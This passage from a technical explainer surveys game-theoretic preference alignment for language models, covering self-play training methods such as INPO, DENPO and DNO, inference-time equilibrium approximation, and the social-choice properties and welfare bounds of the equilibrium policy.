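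h(y, y') = η · [ P(y ≻ π_t | x) − P(y' ≻ π_t | x) ].

INPO draws pairs of responses from the current policy, asks the judge for one verdict on each pair, and minimizes the average of

( h(winner, loser) − η/2 )².

Every pair has the same target, η/2, but averaging over pairs makes the minimum the correct update. Suppose a prompt has two responses, a and b, people prefer a to b with probability 0.8, and the current policy gives each half the time. Response a wins 80% of the comparisons between them, so the average target for a over b is 0.8 × η/2 − 0.2 × η/2 = 0.3η. This equals η times the difference between their win rates against the current policy, 0.65 and 0.35. With more responses, the targets also average over the random partners each response is compared with.

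The proof requires both responses in a pair to be sampled at random from the current policy. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues instead sample eight responses and train on the best and the worst, which they find with a small tournament. They also keep the last policy, although their convergence theorem applies to the equal mixture of all the policies.

### Exploration

Self-play learns only about responses that the current policy samples, so it can miss a rare response that would beat it. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* constructs a game in which INPO stays far from the equilibrium until it has drawn on the order of e^(1/(4τ)) samples, which is about 12 at τ = 0.1 and 7 × 10¹⁰ at τ = 0.01. This is a worst case, and the paper doesn't show how often real prompts resemble it.

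The paper's remedy, ENPO, trains a separate explorer policy to produce the responses on which existing comparisons provide the least information. It also adds a term that keeps the main policy close to its own recent responses. ENPO's sample requirement then no longer grows exponentially in 1/τ, though the theoretical version needs ever larger batches.

A simplified version, DENPO, was used to train Llama 3 8B three times at each of four step sizes. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, DENPO's best average win rate was 47.9% and INPO's was 45.8%. That lead is modest, as the standard deviations between runs were 1.5 and 0.5 points. The difference in stability is much clearer. At the largest step size, INPO's win rate fell to 26.8%, below the untrained model's 28.6%, while DENPO achieved its best average of 47.9%.

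### Approximating the equilibrium at inference time

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and solve a small game for each prompt. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* does this with a method called Best-of-Nash:

1. Sample N responses from the model.
2. Ask a preference model to compare every pair.
3. Use linear programming to find the equilibrium mixture of the N responses.
4. Draw the final response from that mixture.

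Each prompt takes a lot of computation because its 64 samples form 2,016 pairs to compare. The paper's other method, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with exponential-weights updates and averages the results, but it requires the same comparisons.

Both methods did well against reference answers from three datasets, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge:

| Method | TL;DR | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
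|---|---|---|---|
| **Unchanged model** | 62.9% | 44.1% | 23.9% |
| **Best-of-Nash** | 73.5% | 68.8% | 48.8% |
| **Nash Mirror Descent** | 73.1% | 67.8% | 46.7% |

Each figure rests on only 100 prompts, but gains of more than 20 points are too large to be sampling error.

The guarantee that the policy is close to equilibrium is much weaker. The paper bounds the duality gap of Best-of-Nash by 3εC, where ε is the preference model's typical error and C is 1 divided by the probability of the language model's least likely response. The duality gap can never exceed 1, and with five equally likely responses and an error of 0.05, the bound is already 0.75. A real language model gives some responses with probabilities below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so the bound is useless unless the preference model is essentially perfect.

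### An independent test of DNO

Tsai and colleagues re-implemented the practical version of DNO in a paper from 2026. In each of three iterations, the model wrote five responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o rated them from 0 to 6 alongside a response of its own. Training used pairs with a clear gap in ratings, plus some pairs from earlier iterations. These are the length-controlled win rates over GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0:

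| | Before training | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 31.7% | 39.0% | 41.6% | 45.3% |
| **Mistral 7B** | 6.8% | 9.9% | 13.6% | 18.4% |

When a larger open-weight model from the same family did the rating, 62% of the gain remained for Llama and 82% for Mistral.

They then changed parts of the procedure in separate runs with Llama:

| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
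|---|---|---|
| **Full procedure** | 43.9% | 41.8% |
| **No GPT-4o responses** | 37.0% | 40.9% |
| **GPT-4o's response always counts as better** | 35.2% | 42.0% |
| **Only pairs that GPT-4o's response wins** | 38.0% | 38.6% |
| **No pairs from earlier iterations** | 35.0% | 41.6% |

Varying the number of responses per prompt from one to seven changed the length-controlled win rate by at most 2.1 points, and varying the required gap in ratings changed it by at most 2.4.

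The larger effects are less certain than they look. Three of the four changes hardly affected the raw win rate, so most of the apparent benefit depends on the correction for length. The full procedure also produced the longest responses in this comparison. The version without earlier pairs started from a different checkpoint, though it did about as badly when compared with a matched run. Each result comes from a single training run, and the full procedure scored 45.3%, 43.9% and 37.7% in three different set-ups, so differences in implementation can matter as much as the components being tested.

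Tsai and colleagues ran the experiments in 2024 and used GPT-4o as the teacher, judge and opponent, so preference leakage may account for part of the gain. Responses also became longer, from about 2,200 to 3,800 characters for Llama and from 1,400 to 7,500 for Mistral.

The procedure departs from the theory in several ways. A difference between two win rates can't exceed 1, so without rescaling, the theoretical training target can't exceed σ(1) ≈ 0.73, while the DPO loss uses a target of 1. A large gap between ratings on the six-point scale doesn't necessarily mean a large difference in win rate. GPT-4o's own response always came last in the list to be rated, so any position bias would consistently favor or penalize it. Ratings, like rewards, can't represent cyclic preferences among the responses.

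### Why direct optimization often falls short

Zhang and Ranganath tested the simplest case, training a policy to beat its fixed starting model. They used Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, with two datasets. They used the same judge to label the training data and measure the final win rates, which rules out a mismatch between training labels and evaluation. They varied the function h applied to response preferences, the strength of the KL penalty, and whether training used the true judge or an estimate of it.

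None of these choices reliably predicted the result. Weakening the penalty did not always raise the win rate, although in theory it should allow a higher one. On one dataset, with the true judge and policy preference itself as the objective, the win rate was 52% at τ = 1, rose to 66–67% at intermediate values and fell back to 52% at τ = 0.001. On the other dataset, the same objective with the true judge at τ = 1 produced a model that won 45% of comparisons with its starting model. An exact optimizer could not have produced this model, because leaving the starting model unchanged would have scored 50% with no penalty.

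The final value of the training objective predicted the win rate better than any of the design choices did. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that optimization is the main obstacle, and they recommend training with several random seeds. Similarly, Tsai and colleagues found that the choice between two learning rates changed the win rate over an older GPT-4 by 5 to 10 points.

This helps explain why methods such as DNO and INPO use regression-style losses, which are easier to minimize but less closely tied to win rate. Zhang and Ranganath show that a policy's DPO loss can improve while its win rate falls, so developers should choose among checkpoints by measuring win rates.

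### Beating one opponent and reaching an equilibrium

Most of these results are win rates against one fixed opponent, so they provide little information about exploitability. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the policy after five updates beats the starting policy 54% of the time, compared with 50% for the equilibrium, but always playing scissors scores 0.74 against it. Tsai and colleagues' Llama model was close to even with GPT-4o, with 388 wins, 416 losses and one tie, but another model could still beat it easily.

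Tsai and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and the DENPO experiments all used three iterations, which is also far too few for the convergence theorems to apply. After three exact exponential-weights updates from a uniform start over N possible responses, the standard bound on the mixture's exploitability is √(log N / 6). When N is five or more, this bound is above one half, the largest value exploitability can take.

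The gains don't show that the methods handle cyclic preferences either. Zhang and colleagues ran INPO with two judges, a preference model and a Bradley-Terry reward model, and compared it with repeated rounds of DPO. INPO led by 13.0 points with the preference model (41.5% against 28.5%) and by 9.2 points with the reward model (37.5% against 28.3%). A reward model's preferences can't be cyclic, so most of INPO's advantage probably comes from something else, such as its pull toward the reference policy. Tsai and colleagues also used a reward model to train DENPO, and they did not test cyclic preferences.

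The clearest evidence that training can reach an equilibrium comes from games small enough to solve exactly. Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on three options with cyclic preferences. It learned almost exactly the equilibrium mixture, while a policy trained on a reward model settled on a single option.

For a large model, a developer could freeze the trained policy, train new models to beat it, and report the highest win rate any of them achieves. A high win rate would prove that the policy is exploitable, but a low one would be harder to interpret because the new models' training may have failed, as it did for some of Zhang and Ranganath's models against a much weaker opponent.

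## What the equilibrium policy does when people disagree

Training methods aim for a policy that no other policy beats. When response preference describes a population, each comparison is like a vote by a randomly drawn person. An alignment method is then like a voting rule, because it turns people's choices between pairs of responses into a probability for each response. RLHF and the equilibrium policy correspond to two old voting rules, which can produce different winners from the same votes.

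### Fitted rewards rank responses by Borda score

The Borda score of a response, named after the 18th-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, is its average win rate against the responses sampled for comparison:

B(y) = average of P(y ≻ z | x) over sampled responses z.

As mentioned earlier, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to unlimited data ranks responses by this score if it can give every response its own reward. Halpern and colleagues trace this result back to Zermelo and give a short proof:

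1. A small increase in r(y) changes the loss in proportion to the gap between the average win rate that the rewards predict for y and its actual average win rate. At the best fit this gap is zero, so B(y) equals the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over z.
2. That average increases with r(y), so a response with a higher reward also has a higher Borda score.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues show what can go wrong with an example of five people who choose a color. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. The table counts how many people prefer the color in the row to the color in the column:

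| | Red | Blue | Green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| **Blue** | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| **Green** | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Red has the highest Borda score, although blue beats both other colors by 3 to 2. If every pair appears equally often in the data, the fitted rewards imply that people prefer red to blue 58% of the time, but the actual rate is 40%.

Red has the highest Borda score only if green, which is nobody's first choice, makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses. Maura-Rivero and colleagues saw the same dependence on green when they trained Gemma 2 2B on simulated choices from this population. The RLHF model almost always answered red, but switched to blue when they removed green from the options. A model trained by self-play answered blue in both cases.

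One argument for red is that everyone ranks it first or second, while two people in five rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to. Critics of the rule reply that it favors bland answers over distinctive ones.

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair and train only on the winner. If all pairs are equally common, the fitted rewards then rank responses by how many others they beat. In the color example, this puts blue first.

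### When a reward model can't score each response separately

A real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. This can break the link to Borda and even reverse a unanimous preference. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains why with a one-person example.

Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of two features, and the squares of the weights must add up to 1. The features are (1, 0) for response a, (0, 0) for b and (−0.01, 0.01) for c. The person cares twice as much about the second feature as about the first, and so ranks a first, c second and b third. Changing the weights can reduce the loss much only on the two comparisons that involve a, and those depend almost entirely on the first feature. Training therefore puts nearly all the weight on that feature, and the learned reward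 ranks c below b.

With several people, disagreement can limit the weights in a similar way. Hollender and Kraiczy construct cases in which everyone prefers one response to another, but the fitted reward ranks them in the opposite order. Such cases exist for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for some small neural networks, but we can't infer from them how often large reward models misrank responses in this way.

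### What the equilibrium guarantees

Voting theorists call a response that beats every other response a Condorcet winner. If one exists, the equilibrium policy always gives it. To see why, suppose w is the Condorcet winner and a policy gives it with probability p. Against an opponent that always answers w, this policy scores p/2 plus something less than (1 − p)/2, which is below one half unless p is 1.

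When no response beats all the others, a weaker guarantee applies. The Smith set is the smallest nonempty set of responses in which every member beats every response outside the set. In rock-paper-scissors it contains all three moves, and in the color example it contains only blue. If no two responses tie, the equilibrium policy gives only responses in the Smith set. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, prove this roughly as follows:

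1. Suppose an equilibrium policy sometimes gives a response outside the Smith set. Let the opponent use the same policy but redraw until it gets a response inside the set.
2. When the equilibrium policy gives a response inside the set, the two policies draw from the same distribution, so it scores one half on average.
3. When it gives a response outside the set, it scores less than one half. Overall it loses, which an equilibrium policy can't do.

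If the policy never gave a response in the Smith set, any member of the set would beat it.

Exact duplicates don't matter either. If the list of moves in rock-paper-scissors contains rock twice, the equilibrium policy still plays rock a third of the time, split in any way between the two copies. With Borda scores, the second copy would put paper first, because paper beats both copies.

### Near-duplicates and other surprises

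Halpern and colleagues warn that adding a near-duplicate of a response can change the equilibrium policy, however similar the two are. Suppose 50.1% of people prefer a to b, so the policy always answers a. If we add a₂, a slightly reworded copy of a, and 50.1% prefer a₂ to a while 50.1% prefer b to a₂, the three responses form a cycle with equal margins. The policy then gives each response a third of the time, so the probability of b rises from 0 to 1/3.

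This could happen only because a and b were almost tied. If 60% of people preferred a to b, nearly as many would prefer a₂ to b, and b would stay outside the Smith set. But a language model can produce thousands of versions of an answer, so near-ties are probably common.

The equilibrium policy can also make a response less likely when more people prefer it. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists this failure of "monotonicity" as a weakness that the Borda rule doesn't share. Suppose 60% of people prefer a to b, 60% prefer b to c, and 60% prefer c to a. The policy then gives each response a third of the time. If the share who prefer a to b rises to 70%, the probability of a falls to 25% and that of c rises to 50%, because a is now a stronger choice for an opponent and c beats a.

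### How much welfare the votes can hide

A vote shows which response someone prefers but not how much they care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average satisfaction a method can lose as a result. They give each person a utility u(y) between 0 and 1 for every response y, and suppose that the person chooses y over z with probability

σ(η · (u(y) − u(z))).

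The number η sets how strongly choices depend on utility and is unrelated to the step size in training. Someone with utilities of 1 and 0 for two responses picks the better one 73% of the time at η = 1 and almost always at η = 10.

Let U(π) be the average utility of policy π's responses over the whole population. The distortion of a method is the highest possible U divided by the U of the method's policy, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means that the method's policy achieves the highest possible average utility for every population.

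Some loss is unavoidable if each person gives only one comparison. Suppose there are 100 responses and η = 10. For 31.6% of people, response a has a utility of 1 and every other response has a utility of 0. For the other 68.4%, a has a utility of 0 and every other response has a utility of 0.1. The majority's mild preferences balance the minority's strong ones, so every comparison splits 50–50 and no method can tell a from the rest. But the average utility of a is 0.316, while that of each other response is 0.068.

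With one comparison per person and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is about η/2 when η is large. The equilibrium policy achieves exactly this bound. Write π* for the equilibrium policy, π_best for the policy with the highest average utility, and s for σ(η) − 1/2. The proof has three steps:

1. For any two utilities u and v between 0 and 1, σ(η(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ (η/4) · u − s · v. This follows from the shape of the logistic curve, which is steepest at zero, with slope η/4, and then flattens.
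2. Let u be a person's utility for a response from π*, and v their utility for a response from π_best. Averaged over people and responses, the left side is P(π* ≻ π_best) − 1/2. It is at least zero because nothing beats π*.
3. So (η/4) · U(π*) ≥ s · U(π_best), and U(π_best) / U(π*) is at most η/(4s), which equals the bound above.

For reward learning without a KL penalty, the corresponding proof uses the inequality in step 1 twice, so its upper bound is the square of the equilibrium's:

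| η | Equilibrium policy | Reward learning, upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.00 |

When η is large, the worst case for reward learning is at least about η and at most of order η². Noisier choices reduce the possible loss because people with a weak preference more often choose the response they like less, so their choices carry some information about how strong their preferences are.

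Gölz and colleagues prove that when the trained policy must stay close to a reference policy, the distortion of reward learning can grow exponentially with η. The equilibrium policy keeps the same bound relative to the best policy within the same KL limit. In a version of their construction with η = 10, almost everyone has a utility of 0.1 for a, 0 for b and 1 for c, but one person in 5,000 has a utility of 1 for b and 0 for the others. The reference policy almost never gives c, so in practice the trained policy has to choose between a and b.

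Suppose people prefer a to b 73% of the time, but nearly all the data compare a or b with c. Against c, a wins 2.2 comparisons in 10,000 and b wins 2.5, because a few people like b very much. The fitted reward therefore favors b, and RLHF gives b almost every time, for an average utility of 0.0002 instead of 0.1. The equilibrium policy mostly gives a. This is an extreme case, in which the data come from a very different distribution than the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two distributions match.

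All these bounds assume that utilities are comparable between people and that everyone has the same η. They also describe the worst case, so they don't show that the equilibrium policy gives higher average utility on ordinary prompts. Asking each person more questions might help more than changing the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under certain models of preference, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how common each type of person is.

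### The 51% objection

If 51% of people prefer a to b and there are no other responses, the equilibrium policy always answers a, so the other 49% never get the answer they prefer. If two people in a hundred switch their preference from a to b, the policy always answers b. This undercuts the idea that the equilibrium represents a population's diversity, but it is no argument for going back to reward models, because RLHF without a penalty does the same. The equilibrium policy randomizes when majorities form a cycle, and a disagreement between two groups isn't a cycle.

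Majoritarians reply that somebody has to be disappointed, and it is better to disappoint fewer people. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that a model should return the majority's choice whenever there is one. Randomizing doesn't give each group its own answer, because the policy's answers don't depend on who is asking. If 80% of people prefer a, always answering a satisfies 80% of them. Answering a 80% of the time and b 20% of the time satisfies only 68% on average (0.8² + 0.2²). If b is a common mistake about a drug dose, the model shouldn't repeat it in proportion to its popularity.

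This is a good reply for a single prompt, unless the minority cares much more than the majority, but it is weaker over many prompts. Suppose a thousand prompts each split people 51 to 49. If a different 49% lose each time, everyone gets their preferred answer about half the time. If the same 49% always lose, they never get it. Policy preference is the same in both cases, so maximizing it can't protect a permanent minority.

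### Changing the payoff doesn't solve it

One might hope to fix this by changing what the players win. Shi and colleagues replace the payoff P(y ≻ y' | x) with Ψ(P(y ≻ y' | x)) for some function Ψ, and look for the policy with the best minimum payoff. Assuming no ties and a Ψ that is continuous at 1/2, they find exactly which functions keep the guarantees:

- The policy always picks a Condorcet winner if Ψ(t) is at least Ψ(1/2) for t above 1/2, and less than Ψ(1/2) for t below it.
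- It also randomizes whenever there is no Condorcet winner if, in addition, Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) is never less than 2Ψ(1/2).
- It stays inside the Smith set if that sum always equals 2Ψ(1/2).

The identity and the log-odds meet all three conditions. Squaring the preference meets all but the last, and the logarithm meets only the condition for Condorcet winners. For example, suppose three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next 90% of the time, and a fourth response loses to each of them 51% of the time. The logarithm penalizes heavy losses so severely that the policy always gives the fourth response, even though every other response beats it.

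These conditions also matter for a preference model with errors, since its estimates are a distorted version of the true preferences. A Condorcet winner remains the Condorcet winner under these estimates as long as the model gets the majority right on every pair. The Smith guarantee also requires the complement rule, which Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use don't enforce.

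None of these payoffs helps with the 51% case, because a is a Condorcet winner there. A stricter goal is preference matching, which under the Bradley-Terry model means giving each response a probability proportional to e^(r(x, y)). With two responses, the policy would choose a with probability 0.51. Shi and colleagues prove that if the same smooth Ψ has to work for any number of responses, it cannot make the preference-matching policy the only solution for every set of rewards.

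Matching becomes possible if the payoff can depend on the number of responses, n. The payoff is then n − 1 when both players give the same response. Otherwise it is minus the odds that a person prefers the opponent's response. In the 51% case, a policy that matches the shares gets, against an opponent who always answers a,

0.51 × 1 − 0.49 × (0.51/0.49) = 0,

and it also gets 0 against "always b". With three responses, the reward for agreeing would have to be 2 instead of 1. For a language model, n is astronomically large and nobody knows it, so this payoff isn't practical.

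The proof doesn't cover games or reward objectives with a KL penalty. RLHF with τ = 1 matches preferences exactly if the Bradley-Terry model holds and the reference policy gives every response equally often, but real reference policies are far from uniform. If the reference policy gives response *a* 95% of the time and 51% of people prefer *a*, the trained policy gives *a* 95.2% of the time, which reflects the reference policy much more than people's preferences.

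### Answering in proportion to first choices

Kim and colleagues want each response's probability to reflect the share of people who like it best. Drawing a person at random and giving their favorite would do this exactly, but pairwise data don't always determine the shares. Suppose half the population ranks three responses a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a. Every pair splits 50–50, and b is nobody's favorite. Every pair also splits 50–50 if all six rankings are equally common, but then b is the favorite of a third of people.

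The data do limit what the shares can be. People whose favorite is y prefer it to everything else, so their share can't exceed y's lowest win rate. In the color example, the limits are 60% for blue, 40% for red and 0% for green. These add up to 100%, so the shares must equal them. Kim and colleagues work out which shares are consistent with the data and build a policy close to them. This policy gives each response a probability of at least some fraction of its group's share, and it limits how much a group can raise its favorite's probability by misreporting its other preferences. An adjustable setting moves the policy gradually toward the Condorcet winner.

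When people are almost evenly split, answering in proportion to their preferences lowers policy preference very little. If 51% prefer a, a policy that answers a 51% of the time scores 0.495 against "always a". With two responses, the shortfall from 0.5 is largest when 75% prefer a, where the proportional policy scores 0.4375. But the method counts only first choices, so a compromise that everyone ranks second may get no probability. The drug-dose example also shows that some minority answers should get no probability.

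### Offering several responses

A model can also show k responses and let the user choose. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, study how often the user will like at least one of them at least as much as a single response from another policy. The highest win rate a developer can guarantee against any other policy is k/(k + 1), which is 2/3 for two responses and 10/11 for ten.

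Sampling the equilibrium policy k times doesn't achieve this. In the 51% case it produces k copies of a, so an opponent that always answers b still wins 49% of the time, however large k is. A policy that picks a or b with equal probability does much better. With two samples, an opponent that always answers a wins only if both samples are b and the user prefers a, which happens 0.25 × 0.51 = 12.8% of the time. With ten samples, that opponent wins about once in 2,000 comparisons.

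Cai and Zheng find a suitable policy through a game with k + 1 players. Each submits one response, and a player wins if a random person prefers that player's response to all the others. When everyone uses the same policy, each player wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. At an equilibrium, no player can do better by switching, so no single response beats all k samples from the policy more than 1/(k + 1) of the time.

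A developer has to decide in advance how many responses to show. A policy trained for three responses guarantees a win rate of only 1/4 when the user sees one, compared with 1/2 for the ordinary equilibrium. Training is also harder, since no general theorem shows that self-play converges to an equilibrium with three or more players. Somebody has to read the extra responses, or another model has to predict which one the user would pick.

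### Using what the model knows about the user

Much of the conflict disappears if the policy can respond differently to different people. Suppose half of all users have a utility of 1 for a and 0 for b, and the other half the reverse. Any policy that treats them alike has an average utility of 0.5, but one that conditions on each user's type can reach 1.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) applies this to groups of users the developer names beforehand, such as groups based on account settings. The ordinary equilibrium's welfare guarantee covers only the average over the whole population, so a particular group can do much worse. Training a separate policy for each group fails when groups overlap, because a user in two groups can receive only one response. The paper's method, GLHF, trains one policy that depends on all of a user's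 group memberships. With enough data, this policy achieves the same distortion bound as before within every group at once, relative to the best single policy for that group.

They tested GLHF on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. In the group that did worst, the best fixed policy had 1.28 times the average utility of the ordinary equilibrium policy, but only 1.08 times that of GLHF. Choosing among four coffees is very different from choosing among a language model's responses, and GLHF can protect only groups that the developer thought to name and can recognize.
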